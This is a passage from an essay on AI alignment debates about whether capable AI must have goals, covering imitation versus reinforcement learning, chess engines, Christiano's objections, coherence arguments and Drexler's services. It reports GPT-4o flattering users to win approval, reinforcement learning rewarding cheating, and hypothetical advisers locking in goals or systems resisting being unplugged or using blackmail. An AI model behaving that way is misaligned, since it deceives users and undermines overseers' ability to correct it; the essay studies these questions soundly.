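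Byrnes does not think that sticking to language models would keep us safe. He argues that if they continue to rely mainly on imitation, they will never get far beyond what humans have written, and someone will eventually build superintelligence by another method that relies on planning. The other possibility is that someone will find a way to take language models far beyond human knowledge, which he thinks is possible only by giving them the full power of planning. He expects the first outcome, but says it hardly matters which one happens, because both lead to ruthlessness by default.

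In the discussion below the post, he used a thought experiment to explain why he thinks imitation has this limit. Millions of language models are sealed in a box with a virtual world and no human contact, and someone opens the box after the equivalent of thousands of years. He asked whether the models would have made as much progress as humanity has since 30,000 BC.

Byrnes thinks this is impossible for language models as we know them. They would need to store their discoveries, which they could do by writing notes and reading them back, but he thinks they handle a large body of interconnected ideas badly when it is entirely missing from their training. He doubts that humans could build up knowledge through notes alone either. If a series of people who had never seen linear algebra had to invent it, each working for one hour and leaving notes for the next, nobody would have time to absorb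 the ideas and add to them, however good the notes were.

The models would therefore have to keep changing their weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network, and they would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right, their errors would accumulate. Byrnes concludes that the box would have to select ideas by their results. Over the centuries, this selection would dilute what the models had learned from people, until none of their original decency was left.

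Byrnes is persuasive that ideas must be tested against results, but such tests don't have to shape the motives of whoever produced the ideas. A proof checker accepts any valid proof, whether its author wanted fame or just enjoyed the problem. Byrnes also needs to show that the training that stores new discoveries would wear away the models' restraint. Humans made thousands of years of progress without losing their concern for each other, and he would attribute this to the social instincts each generation is born with. Models in the box would have no such instincts unless their builders supplied a substitute.

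### What the commenters disputed

The commenter who had argued that honesty might earn more also asked why there should be only two explanations for impressive feats. Byrnes replied that conventional programming can also achieve them, but he doesn't think it leads to superintelligence. He said that if there were another plausible route, many people would be working on it and he would have heard of it. The commenter suggested letting models think for a long time and then training them on their best work. Byrnes thought the models would also learn their own mistakes, build on them and get "dumber not smarter", though he assumed that people were already trying this and would find out whether it worked. His claim that there are only two routes is a judgement about the methods known today, and a new method could overturn it.

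The commenter Levoso pointed out that an optimist could accept that language models will become planners and still expect them to have human-like goals, because developers would have built them on imitation of humans. Another participant thought it more than 50% likely that this would work, though they were more nervous about superintelligence. They thought developers could give a model a good character and keep reinforcing it as the model learned.

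Byrnes replied that character training relies on patterns in human writing. People who write that they will be honest usually go on to be honest, so a model that has learned from them will tend to do the same. The further a model drifts from human writing, the less reason there is to expect this. AlphaGo is a small precedent for his worry. Its policy first learned to imitate human experts, and reinforcement learning then redirected it towards winning. But a Go program has no opportunity to treat anyone well or badly, so this example doesn't show whether restraint would survive reinforcement learning.

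Levoso also thought Byrnes was reading "imitation" too narrowly, since humans invented writing and a perfect imitator of humans could have invented it too. Byrnes answered that he doesn't consider the models' imitation shallow. He thinks a model can imitate Joe as he is today, and Joe after a month of studying category theory (a branch of abstract mathematics), but can't imitate Joe's learning well enough to develop a subject that nobody has invented.

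Levoso replied that this would make language models bad imitators but wouldn't show that imitation has a limit. That seems right. If a model could learn how to do research from long records of people doing it, it might go far beyond human knowledge and keep human restraint, in which case neither alternative would apply. Levoso still expects that developers who got models to succeed in the box would probably make them ruthless by accident.

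### How much ability comes from imitation

Levoso's other objection was that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of training, so older evidence about where models get their abilities may soon be outdated. Byrnes defended his premise at length in *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026). He is discussing reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The model makes many attempts, the program marks them, and training strengthens whatever the model did in the successful ones.

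Byrnes cites a guess that reinforcement learning takes up 20% of the computing power used in training, and says the share could be more than half. But a model can learn something from every token it predicts, while from a long attempt at a problem it may learn only whether the final answer was right. He estimates that even with half the computing power, reinforcement learning might supply 0.01% of the information a model gains in training.

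He also compares how much each kind of training improves the chance of success. In an invented example, a model producing random output has a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of completing a task. Imitation raises this to 0.1%, and reinforcement learning raises it to 90%. The number of times each one doubles the chance is

$$\log_2\frac{10^{-3}}{10^{-100}}\approx 322 \quad\text{for imitation,}\qquad \log_2\frac{0.9}{10^{-3}}\approx 10 \quad\text{for reinforcement learning.}$$

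This is a fair way to measure how far the model is from random noise, but many of those 322 doublings go towards things like writing recognisable sentences. A reader of the post similarly argued that knowing which pastry a bakery is famous for takes up space in a model but has no bearing on its goals, while a small change to the goals could matter enormously. Byrnes largely agreed, but added that models also pick up goal-like habits from imitation, such as following "I'm cold" with a decision to put on a coat.

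The last few doublings matter most on long tasks. Byrnes gives the example of a problem requiring 20 correct steps. A model with a 10% chance of getting each step right will essentially never solve it (0.1^20 = 10⁻²⁰), but if reinforcement learning raises that chance to 95%, it will succeed about 36% of the time. He doesn't think this should count as a genuinely new solution, because the model could already take every step. But MIRI's argument about long tasks depends on this kind of reliability. So reinforcement learning could be responsible for most of a model's tenacity even if nearly all its knowledge came from imitation.

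### Experiments on what reinforcement learning adds

Byrnes relies partly on 2025 work by Yue and colleagues, which found that when a model trained with reinforcement learning could solve a problem, the base model (the same model before that training) generally could too, given perhaps a thousand attempts. A model with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a thousand attempts. Also in 2025, Karan and Du brought a base model to a comparable level to the trained models without further training, by using a better method of sampling its answers.

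In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), Venhoff and colleagues tried to make base models reason like trained ones by steering their internal activity towards particular kinds of reasoning. They needed to steer only about 5–12% of the tokens in each problem to recover most of the difference made by reinforcement learning. They concluded that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use the reasoning methods it already has, whereas imitating a stronger model can teach it new ones.

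Liu and colleagues disagreed in 2025, claiming that reinforcement learning can produce solutions the base model would never find in any number of attempts. Byrnes notes that their graphs stop at 256 attempts, far too few to rule out the base model finding a solution that depends on a long series of unlikely steps. He is also cautious about the papers that support his view, because they tested older, openly available models.

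Research from 2026 has not settled the dispute. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains that ordinary reinforcement learning struggles to go beyond the base model because, if the model never solves a problem, it has no successful attempt to strengthen. The paper proposes a curriculum to overcome this limit. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training on smaller tasks the model can already solve lets it build complex chains of reasoning that the base model lacked. In *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* (2026), researchers used imitation to teach a model individual facts and reinforcement learning to teach it to connect them. The model then did better than the baseline on new questions that required four or five connections.

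Two papers from October 2026 are closer to Byrnes's view. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* attributes the gain from reinforcement learning on hard competition problems to "a few decisions the base model would not make". It also cites a finding by Wang and colleagues that much of the gain from reinforcement learning can come from a short opening cue, such as starting the answer with "Alright". *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* finds that reinforcement learning broadly preserves the base model's tendencies, because it strengthens every strategy that works on the training problems, while imitation strengthens only the strategies in the examples. This finding is reassuring if only honest strategies work, but reinforcement learning will also strengthen cheating if cheating satisfies the program that checks the answers.

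Much of this disagreement is about whether a new combination of familiar steps counts as a new ability. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports recent work suggesting that reinforcement learning can extend what a model can do only after imitation has given it the basic skills. This evidence supports Byrnes's claim that imitation provides most of the materials, but it doesn't show that models owe almost all their ability to imitation, especially on long tasks, where success depends on combining those materials reliably.

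Byrnes makes a stronger point when he compares language models with AlphaZero, which surpassed centuries of human knowledge of chess and Go in 72-hour training runs. He sees nothing on that scale from reinforcement learning in language models. These models have produced new mathematical results, but he says mathematicians can understand them using concepts they already know or can find in textbooks.

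### What would count against Byrnes

Even if the premise is true, it is only partly reassuring. Byrnes thinks reinforcement learning dilutes the decency that models get from imitation, though he doesn't know how quickly. He contrasts recent models with Microsoft's 2023 Bing chatbot, Sydney, which he says had no reinforcement learning. Sydney behaved very badly, but in a recognisably human way, whereas recent models sometimes pursue a goal ruthlessly. He argues that if reinforcement learning has already had this effect while contributing so little to the models, using more of it is likely to make things worse.

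A commenter asked Byrnes what would change his mind, and he named some results that would at least confuse him. He would definitely be confused if a company trained a language model by reinforcement learning alone, with no imitation, and it turned out not to be ruthless. He would probably be confused if a model stayed decent after so much reinforcement learning that its written reasoning was no longer recognisable as any language.

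Companies still start by training models to imitate people. Byrnes considers the models' written reasoning mostly legible and takes this as a sign that reinforcement learning hasn't transformed them. One reader objected that reasoning can remain readable while leaving out much of what determines the answer. Byrnes accepted that models might develop some new ways of thinking without this showing in the text, but not that they could change completely. On his account, the decent behaviour of today's models is to be expected from imitation, and is little evidence of how a system that had moved beyond human data would behave.

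## The case that an engine's goal exists only inside the game

Byrnes is willing to call a chess program ruthless, so long as it only plays chess. Other critics think even this concedes too much. They argue that an engine's goal exists only inside the game, and that we can learn nothing from it about what a machine would pursue in the world.

In February 2026, a user called zulupineapple made this case on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers publish. The post, *Chess bots do not have goals*, disputes MIRI's use of chess programs in *The Problem*. A MIRI employee who had worked on *The Problem* replied at length.

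### What an engine ignores

zulupineapple lists things that a player who was trying to win might do and an engine doesn't. If its opponent makes an illegal move, the engine neither claims the game nor cheats in return. It doesn't seek out more games so that it can win more often, and it doesn't try to frustrate human opponents or lure weak ones into mistakes. Deeper networks and longer training wouldn't change this, zulupineapple argues, because the training never rewarded such behaviour.

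The post gets some details wrong. It claims that an engine doesn't know that successive positions come from the same game, but AlphaZero and Leela receive several earlier positions as input. Engines can also set traps for weaker players. A discussion in *shortform 2* describes a hypothetical agent that would play a theoretical blunder if it knew its opponent wouldn't punish it, and gives LeelaQueenOdds, which starts without its queen, as a partial example. But Leela can set traps only by moving pieces.

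The post also calls it odd to say that an engine is trying to win when it receives no reward for winning after training. But a planner doesn't need a reward while it plays. Leela ranks moves by their expected result whether or not anyone is still training its network.

The post's main argument is that different objectives can produce the same moves during a game but different behaviour outside it. An engine would play the same moves whether it aimed to checkmate the opponent in this game, to win as many games as possible, or to win the highest possible share of the games it played. After the game, the first aim would leave it with nothing to do, the second would lead it to find another opponent, and the third would lead it to retire after a single win with a perfect record. Because the play is identical, all three aims would earn the same scores in training, so the scores could never favour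 one over the others.

zulupineapple concludes that many objectives look like "trying to win" when the only options are legal moves, that few of them still look like it in the real world, and that nothing in training would pick out those few. Training might even work against them, since any part of the network that dealt with the world would be wasted on chess.

The first part of this argument has the same weakness as the power-seeking theorem that Thorstad criticised. We can't learn which objectives training will produce by counting the possible ones. The point about wasted capacity is better, because it gives a reason to expect a network trained only on chess positions to learn nothing else. It applies less well to a language model, which has learned about people, money and off switches before anyone trains it to play chess.

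A reader of Soares's essay on long tasks made a similar objection. A chess program does nothing to stop someone who flips the board, swaps the pieces or refuses to carry out its moves. The reader argued that if the program "wants" to win in Soares's sense, then we can't infer anything about how an AI will behave in the world from the fact that it wants something in that sense. If the program doesn't want to win, the reader said, then an AI can make excellent long-term plans without wanting anything.

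Soares could accept the first option for chess programs, since he credits them with only a little of this kind of wanting. A program can return to its aim only after obstacles it can detect and respond to, which for an engine are the opponent's moves. He expects more such wanting from a general agent because of long tasks, and the reader is right that we couldn't have learned this reason from chess.

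### A goal defined by its search space

*The fantasies around “basic AI drives”*, a December 2018 blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems research project at Utrecht University, makes a more sweeping version of the argument in reply to Omohundro. Like Samuel, the project holds that the goals belong to the people who write the program. They define both the algorithm and the search space, which is the range of possibilities the algorithm goes through, and using a neural network instead of hand-written rules makes no difference. The project accepts, however, that designers may find it useful to talk as if programs had goals, which is Dennett's intentional stance.

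That concession does not affect the project's main objection. The project argues that an engine's goal has meaning only relative to the search space people defined it for. On this view, it makes no sense to suggest that a chess program with enough computing power would start looking for ways to win outside the game. The project calls this "impossible by definition".

We can make the objection more precise by writing out how a planner chooses. Leaving aside the opponent's replies, it takes the action

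$$a^{*}=\arg\max_{a\in A}\,U\bigl(M(s,a)\bigr),$$

where *A* is the action set, *s* is the current situation, *M* is the world model and *U* is the objective. In Stockfish, threatening the opponent isn't in *A*, *M* couldn't predict what a threat would do, and *U* has no score for a frightened grandmaster.

This also explains a LessWrong commenter's remark that chess programs do nothing like what Omohundro's paper describes, and wouldn't even with infinite computing power. Extra computing power lets an engine look further ahead, but it doesn't change *A*, *M* or *U*. With unlimited computing power, Stockfish could follow every line to the end of the game and work out whether each position was won, drawn or lost. It would then play perfect chess and do nothing else.

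An engine pursues instrumental goals within the game. It protects its queen for the same reason that Omohundro's robot protects its power supply, and will sacrifice the queen when that improves its chances of winning. So Omohundro's reasoning applies to engines, but only to what they do on the board.

Responsible Intelligent Systems reads Omohundro as warning that even simple chess algorithms are dangerous, but his example was a robot that could act in the world. Another LessWrong commenter argued that an engine and a general AI whose goal is to play chess differ in their architecture rather than their goals. The commenter wrote that the more flexibly a system can think and the more of the world it can sense, the more likely it is to reach its goal in a way nobody intended.

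The Utrecht project concedes much of this. It says we could expect a chess program to find the tactics Omohundro describes if people gave it actions beyond the game. It adds that if we taught chess to a military drone that can identify and kill combatants, we shouldn't be surprised when it killed its opponent. But it argues that this doesn't help Omohundro, because anyone who starts with such a program has assumed what they were trying to prove.

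This concession means that most of the argument does not apply to general agents, because companies deliberately give them a wide range of actions to make them useful. But the drone example assumes too much. The drone would have a reason to kill its opponent only if its world model could predict that this would end the game and its objective counted the result as a win. If it used Stockfish's evaluation, which scores only the position on the board, shooting the opponent would not improve its score.

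The project also argues that a fully general search space may not make sense, because it would have to be infinite in many dimensions, including concepts, time and experiences, and it is unclear how any algorithm could handle that.

This is a good reason to doubt that a machine could search through everything, but a general agent doesn't have to. AlphaZero's policy already directs its search towards a few promising moves, and a language model can similarly suggest a few sensible actions. Language-model agents act by writing text and computer commands, and their developers didn't need to list in advance everything the agents could achieve with them.

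### Deep Blue as a tool

The idea that a chess program has no aims of its own was familiar by the time IBM's Deep Blue played the world champion, Garry Kasparov, who reported feeling an "alien intelligence" across the board. Ford and Hayes (1997), in *What's Wrong With HAL?*, thought this alienness was worth celebrating. They described Deep Blue as a tool, like a scientific calculator, that works out a good move from a position and "doesn't have its own agenda".

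They suggested thinking of the match as one between Kasparov and a person using Deep Blue to choose his moves. This person did remarkably well for someone who knew so little chess. They still considered Deep Blue intelligent. If a dog were the second-best chess player in the world, they wrote, everyone would agree that it was a very smart dog, even if it couldn't hold a conversation.

Their title refers to HAL, the spaceship computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL has to keep secrets from the crew, its relationship with them breaks down, and it becomes paranoid. Ford and Hayes argued that this could happen only because HAL's makers had built it to think and feel so much like a human. Byrnes thinks nearly the opposite, that imitating people is what keeps language models decent. HAL is fictional, but the Sydney chatbot, which by Byrnes's account behaved badly in a recognisably human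 way, shows that Ford and Hayes were partly right.

Calling Deep Blue a tool is less helpful for understanding what makes a program safe. A person carried out Deep Blue's moves, but Leela's bots play on Lichess without one and are just as harmless. Knowing that a machine has only the purpose it was built for isn't reassuring either. Wiener's war machine also had only that purpose, and he feared it because its makers might have chosen the wrong one.

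Deep Blue shows that a machine can do something very difficult without using every means that would help. In another LessWrong discussion, one participant imagined a system that ensures it beats a grandmaster by asking how his trip to Madrid went, hinting that it knows about his affair. The other participant agreed that such a system would win more reliably. But a program can play chess very well without blackmail, so selecting programs for how well they play won't necessarily produce one that uses it.

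### What MIRI's employee and the critic said to each other

The first person to reply to zulupineapple read MIRI as claiming only that a superintelligence would be as relentless in the real world as Stockfish is within its legal moves. Zulupineapple thought this didn't avoid the problem, because all AI is trained in domains that are narrow to some extent, and no training environment can be as complex as the world. Zulupineapple asked for a better example of a goal-oriented AI in a complex domain.

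The MIRI employee doubted that training would need to be so complex. Developers might train AI programmers, which would help train AI scientists, which would help build a superintelligence. There is also a large market for virtual AI training environments, and it isn't clear how realistic these have to be. The employee didn't give the kind of example zulupineapple had asked for.

Another commenter came closer by contrasting AlphaGo with GPT-4o. AlphaGo could learn almost nothing about its opponent from the moves on a Go board, but GPT-4o learned to win users' approval by flattering them. This shows that a system with broader training can learn to influence the people it deals with. If GPT-4o's training rewarded approval, the example also fits zulupineapple's view that a system learns what its training rewards.

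zulupineapple then asked whether MIRI believes that narrow AI is easy to make safe however intelligent it is, and whether AI will become dangerously goal-oriented only because people deliberately make it so. The employee rejected the second suggestion, and said that nobody they had spoken to at MIRI held it. They broadly agreed with the first, and explained why in terms of outputs. A chess program has so few possible outputs that its developers could generate them all in advance and check whether any was liable to kill everyone. Nobody can do this for a general system.

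A chess move takes a piece from one of 64 squares to one of the other 63, so there are at most 4,032 moves to check, not counting the choice of piece when a pawn promotes. A language model that chooses each token from a list of 50,000 can produce 50,000^100, or about 10^470, different texts of 100 tokens.

A short list of outputs makes a system easy to check only if we also know what each output will do. A system that can answer only "yes" or "no" has two outputs, neither dangerous in itself, but its answer could be disastrous if a government asked it whether to launch a missile. The employee allowed for this by referring to all possible outputs "in all possible deployment settings". Chess moves are easy to check because almost nobody uses them for anything but chess.

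On reflection, zulupineapple decided that the right test was how narrow a system's training is, not how many outputs it has. They expected that a language model trained to play chess, though able to write anything, would never develop a preference for chess or a desire to win, either in what it did or in how it described itself, because the training wouldn't reward such things. At most, they thought, it might learn some search methods that it could use on other tasks.

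This example separates the two tests, because the model has an enormous number of outputs but only narrow training in chess. It also shows that "narrow training" is ambiguous, because the model was trained on a very broad range of human writing before it was trained on chess. Unlike Stockfish, it could therefore understand what bribing an opponent or tampering with the scoreboard would mean. The employee never replied to this example.

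They also discussed a program that proves theorems. The employee guessed that the vast majority of such programs would be safe even under heavy optimisation, though some ways of building one might lead to dangerous behaviour outside its training. zulupineapple welcomed this and suggested using a safe prover to work out how to align more general systems. If that worked, the prover would be a very useful AI with no dangerous goals. But someone would first have to state the alignment problem as a theorem, and a proof about an agent would be only as reliable as its assumptions about the world.

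### Where they disagree about more than a word

zulupineapple complained that *The Problem* uses the word "goal" some 80 times without defining it. They proposed two definitions. On the first, a simple description of the objective must predict what the system does, and "trying to win" fails this test outside the game. On the second definition, a system is oriented towards a goal if it moves towards it more than away from it. A superintelligence would almost certainly meet this standard, but we could conclude very little from that about its long-term behaviour.

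The employee agreed that "goal-oriented" isn't a simple concept but didn't define it, to avoid adding to the confusion. They later said *The Problem* was for a general audience. zulupineapple thought it more important to convince AI researchers, who might be put off by the lack of definitions.

MIRI's employee and zulupineapple disagree about chess engines only over the word "goal". MIRI's employee says that Stockfish has a goal and can do very little about it. zulupineapple says that a goal that exists only inside the game isn't really the goal of winning. Both descriptions lead to the same predictions about what the program will do, and neither writer expects it to protest at an illegal move, look for more opponents or resist being switched off.

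They do disagree about whether useful AI has to be goal-oriented. The employee was inclined to think so, but accepted that today's general systems may not pursue their goals especially robustly and that this robustness may be hard to improve. zulupineapple replied that improving it would be "unnecessary and even suicidal", and that arguments for catastrophe assume robust goals without explaining why AI must have them. MIRI's explanation is that an AI needs persistence to finish long tasks. An AI that reliably finished such tasks but was easy to distract from them would be evidence against that explanation.

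The language model trained to play chess is a less decisive test than it seems. If it showed no desire to win outside the game, zulupineapple would be right about chess, but the result needn't surprise Soares, who also thinks an AI may end up pursuing something other than what its developers trained it for. He expects a sufficiently capable AI to pursue some target robustly, whereas zulupineapple sees no reason why any simple description of a goal should fit what it does in the world. To tell who is right, we would have to look for any outcome the model keeps bringing about in unfamiliar situations, whether or not it is related to chess.

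## The case that general ability does not require a fixed goal

In his objection to Soares's essay on long tasks, Paul Christiano accepts that AI systems are getting better at such tasks but doubts that this ability has to come with a goal of the system's own. He notes that a system might keep bringing about an outcome only because someone keeps asking for it.

Two other critics, the physicist David Deutsch and the AI researcher Richard Loosemore, think that a mind general enough to be dangerous could question whatever goal its makers gave it. Deutsch's machine might refuse a request that Christiano's would carry out. Neither would be much like Stockfish, which has the same objective in every game and cannot question it.

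### Ability on request

Christiano imagines a system that gives good answers when asked which action can be expected to produce the most X. We can test whether it wants X by asking the same question about Y. If it answers just as well, it is only using its knowledge of which actions lead to which results. If its advice about Y still serves X, it wants X in the sense that matters for safety.

The formula for a planner's choice changes in one respect. A chess engine's developers choose *U*, the objective, in advance, while Christiano's system receives it as part of the question:

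$$a^{*}(s,U)=\arg\max_{a\in A}\,U\bigl(M(s,a)\bigr).$$

The chess engine Leela already lets users change its objective to a small extent. When a user changes its draw setting, the next search uses the new objective, and the program has no mechanism for preserving the old one.

Soares would say that an AI system wants X if it reliably overcomes obstacles to X. Christiano replies that language models already do this when asked, and that nobody disputes it, but that anyone can change what a model "wants" by changing the prompt. He says arguments about AI risk rely on a stronger sense of "want", in which people can't control what the AI wants and can't test it properly. He accuses Soares of using the weaker sense to show that capable AI will want things, then relying on the stronger one to show that this is dangerous.

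Suppose a town council wants to open a swimming pool in six months. Every working day, a clerk tells an AI adviser what has happened and asks which action would do most to get the pool open on time. When the tiler goes bankrupt, the adviser finds another. When the planning office rejects the drawings, it suggests changes. After three months, the council decides it would rather have a library. The next morning the clerk asks about the library instead, and the adviser recommends cancelling the order for pool tiles that it had recommended the day before.

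For three months, the clerk and the adviser together tenaciously pursued the behavioural goal of opening the pool. But the council could replace that goal by changing the question, whereas MIRI's ball-rolling AI would treat a change of goal as another obstacle.

The clerk has to ask the adviser every day because nobody could write down the whole plan in advance. Even in chess, a plan that covered 20 possible replies to each of 40 moves would have 20^40, or about 10^52, branches. The adviser could instead recommend handing the project to another system that can react to events, but then the town would have to worry about that system's goals.

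Asking every day doesn't remove all the danger, because the adviser may foresee that the council will change its mind. Suppose there is a 20% chance of this, and that the pool will otherwise open on time with probability 0.9. The adviser could recommend a contract with a ruinous cancellation fee, which would cut the chance of a change of mind to 5% but lower the other probability to 0.88. The chances of opening the pool are

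$$\begin{aligned}
\text{ordinary contract:}\quad & 0.80\times 0.90=0.72,\\
\text{ruinous fee:}\quad & 0.95\times 0.88=0.836.
\end{aligned}$$

An adviser that answers the clerk's question correctly will recommend the fee. It passes Christiano's test because it would help with a library just as readily the next day, but by then the town may be unable to afford one. Being able to switch objectives is therefore only part of what makes an adviser safe. The clerk's question also has to include what the council would object to.

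### Judging one step at a time

Ryan Greenblatt, another alignment researcher, described a way to include human judgement in the training. In his example, developers want an AI to accomplish objectives over six months. A person reviews what the AI did during one hour and rates each action by how good it seems for the long-term objective. The rating doesn't depend on how the project turns out.

Greenblatt thinks an AI trained like this is much more likely to want the rater to think well of its actions than to want the long-term outcome. The ratings will sometimes differ from what would work best, and he expects the differences to make the AI safer. For example, a rater who noticed the ruinous fee could mark the action down at once.

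This might make the AI worse at long projects, but Greenblatt thinks it's unclear how much worse. He also points out that training on long-term results is very expensive. A six-month project has only one final result but about 1,000 hours of work that someone could rate.

Greenblatt compared this to a company, which can pursue a plan for years even though many of its employees only want to satisfy their bosses. Another commenter objected that the employees still want something, and so do the bosses above them. Greenblatt agreed, but said that the danger depends on how far in the future the wanted outcomes are.

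The scheme's weak point is the rater, because an AI that wants good ratings has a reason to make its work look better than it is, as GPT-4o did when it learned to flatter its users. Christiano thinks that a system that earns high reward in many contexts is particularly likely to want reward, or something correlated with it, and that this tendency grows as models become more competent. He therefore expects more powerful systems to want things, but he denies that the ability to do long tasks shows that they do.

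### Whether the whole arrangement wants something

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, defended Soares. He agreed that an AI that wanted only what its prompt told it to want would be very safe, but he said it would still want something. He thought we should first establish that AIs that are good at long tasks also want things, and then ask whether people will be able to see and control what they want.

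Kokotajlo was replying to Greenblatt, who had pointed to the language-model agents of 2023. People wrote the prompts and the surrounding program that kept such an agent on task, and they could read its intermediate goals in its written reasoning. Nobody understood the model itself, but it didn't need long-term goals for the agent to achieve a long-term result.

But Greenblatt said the reassurance would no longer apply if developers used a lot of reinforcement learning and most of the agents' power came from it. Developers have since used far more of it, though Byrnes and his critics disagree about how much of the models' ability comes from it. We therefore can't assume that Greenblatt's description of 2023 applies to the agents of 2026.

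One commenter tried to state the opposing case as its supporters would. In this argument, the language model itself may contain nothing that cares about the world, but it becomes part of a system that pursues a result when a program repeatedly prompts it for ways to advance a project. People will want this system to deal with harder obstacles, so they will give it more freedom to act. It could eventually become dangerous without anyone training a network that had goals of its own. The commenter did not expect this, because they saw strong forces against it and safer ways to make such systems useful.

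*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* includes a dialogue in which one speaker says the danger comes from how hard it is to search for a plan, though people look for it in the AI that makes decisions. On this view, a difficult aim needs a powerful plan, and it is hard to specify a search for powerful plans that excludes the ones that kill everyone, so an AI that only writes plans has the same problem.

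This is a good answer to the claim that an adviser is safe because it only gives advice. The cancellation fee would trap the council whether the adviser or the clerk signed the contract. This answer is weaker against Greenblatt's proposal, because there a person judges each step. Even so, a harmful plan could consist of steps that all look harmless.

Another of Soares's readers asked how far skill at one task carries over to another. Suppose a system fails to achieve X with probability at most ε. Let δ be the probability of meeting an obstacle that would prevent it from achieving Y but not X. Then

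$$P(\text{failure at }Y)\le \varepsilon+\delta.$$

If X is opening the pool and Y is opening the library, most of the obstacles are the same. With ε = 1% and δ = 5%, the system will open the library at least 94% of the time (1 − ε − δ). If Y is instead finishing the pool against the council's will, the system would face lawyers, police and people trying to unplug it. If that raises δ to 90%, the guaranteed success rate is only 9%.

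The system might still do much better than that, but its record of building pools wouldn't be evidence of this, because nobody was trying to stop it. The reader thought the argument for danger must also assume that the easiest way to learn a hard task is to learn a much more general skill that also works against determined opponents. They found this plausible, but thought a highly capable AI might just as well remain specialised in what it was built to do.

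Christiano asked Soares to name a task that AI won't be able to do until it wants things. One commenter predicted that AI would write books with foreshadowing without goals that carry over from one situation to another. The commenter gave an 85% probability to a version of this prediction in which the AI was basically as much a tool as GPT-4. Someone else replied that nobody knows how to measure whether an AI is a tool. A third person suggested trade as a test, since an AI that reliably bargains on its own behalf must want what it bargains for.

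### Consistency without a goal

Omohundro's argument about his chess robot relied on the claim that a rational agent will maximise expected utility, which people usually support with coherence arguments. Shah explains in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* that an agent that does not maximise expected utility must be following a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy would never do worse and would do better in at least one situation. For example, Omohundro's driver, who circles between Memphis, New York and Chicago, would do better to stay at home.

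Rohin Shah denies that this tells us anything about an agent's goals, because any behaviour at all maximises some utility function. Let π be a complete description of what an agent does in every situation, and let *h* be a history of everything that happens. We can define

$$u(h)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if every action the agent takes in } h \text{ follows } \pi,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

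An agent always gets the highest possible score if its goal is defined as doing whatever it does. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the example of a creature that lies on the ground twitching, which may want to make those twitches in that order. Omohundro's driver may likewise enjoy the tour, and an airline hasn't tricked you if you pay to fly to Paris and then pay to fly home.

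According to *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Shah argues that maximising a utility function doesn't make a system goal-directed, because any behaviour maximises some utility function and not all behaviour is goal-directed. The comment accepts this as technically sound but argues that Shah misses an important connection between maximising a utility function and being goal-directed.

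Katja Grace agrees that coherence rules out no behaviour, but thinks it can still make some kinds of behaviour more likely. An agent can look consistent from the outside while its actual preferences conflict. In one of her examples, two couples are sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy to stay there, while the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Neither car is moving, but the second couple will probably drive off once they agree.

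Her other example is a bot that buys you a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades you to a $7 membership that includes morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. You now pay $6 for a worse membership than the $5 one. If the bot really likes buying things in that order, there is nothing to correct. But if it wants you to have both a good membership and more money, the bot and its makers have a reason to change its behaviour.

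Grace expects an agent that corrects its inconsistencies to waste less effort and therefore pursue its existing aims more forcefully. But nobody knows how strong the pressure toward consistency is, and humans are still inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years, so she doesn't conclude that advanced AI will be goal-directed.

Her argument only partly repairs the coherence argument. The gym bot becomes more effective because it already cares about memberships and money, and a bot that cared about keeping its promises would become better at keeping them. Consistency leads to a chess engine's kind of goal only if the agent also cares mainly about how things turn out. Training can make this true. If developers score a trading program on its final balance, trading in circles will lower its score, and training will discourage it. The prediction then depends on what developers reward, and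 the theorems add little to it.

### Drexler's services

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that general ability need not belong to a single agent. He calls his alternative comprehensive AI services. Each service does a particular job, such as translating a document or testing a design, with limited resources and time. When people need something new, other services help develop a service for it.

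Together, the services could eventually do any job, including AI research. Their generality comes from the ability to keep developing new services, so no single service needs a plan for the world or has a reason to keep running after its task is done. To build the pool, the council might ask one service for several designs, have a second look for faults in them, and have a third estimate the costs. Council members would then choose among the results.

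Human organisations also use this arrangement. It has an advantage over a single adviser because the service that looks for faults is not trying to get the pool built, so it could point out the cancellation fee. But the services would check each other less well if their developers had built them all from the same model, since they might all miss the same faults.

Long tasks are harder to divide. If a project has a hundred obstacles, someone has to notice that a service has failed, decide what to do next and remember what the project is for. The tenacity would come from this coordinating work. If people do it, the project will go at their pace. If they hand it to an AI coordinator, they will again have an agent with a long-term aim, although they may be able to limit its powers and replace it easily.

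Several of Soares's readers expected people to delegate tasks to AI agents. One argued that users will quickly turn any system that answers questions into an agent, because they want things done for them. Another feared that anyone willing to train a personal agent by reinforcement learning would gain so much power that many would be tempted to do it. Drexler's proposal shows that general ability doesn't require such agents, but he doesn't claim that nobody could build them, and people may still prefer them because they are convenient.

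### A mind that could question its goal

Christiano and Drexler want machines whose aims people can choose. Deutsch thinks such a machine would not be generally intelligent. He considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could think about anything a person can, to be the opposite of narrow AI.

In his essay *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), David Deutsch argues that engineers improve a narrow program by making it better meet the criterion they chose. A chess engine that sometimes preferred an interesting defeat would therefore be worse. In his view, a general mind has to create ideas that nobody specified, including ideas about what is worth doing. An AGI could learn chess, get bored and refuse to play. Deutsch therefore considers the ability to disobey essential to AGI, and he compares imposing a fixed purpose on such a mind to slavery.

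If he is right, making chess engines stronger brings us no closer to AGI, and chess engines are about the worst available model of how an AGI would behave. But his view is less comforting than Christiano's, because a mind that can revise its goals might choose worse ones.

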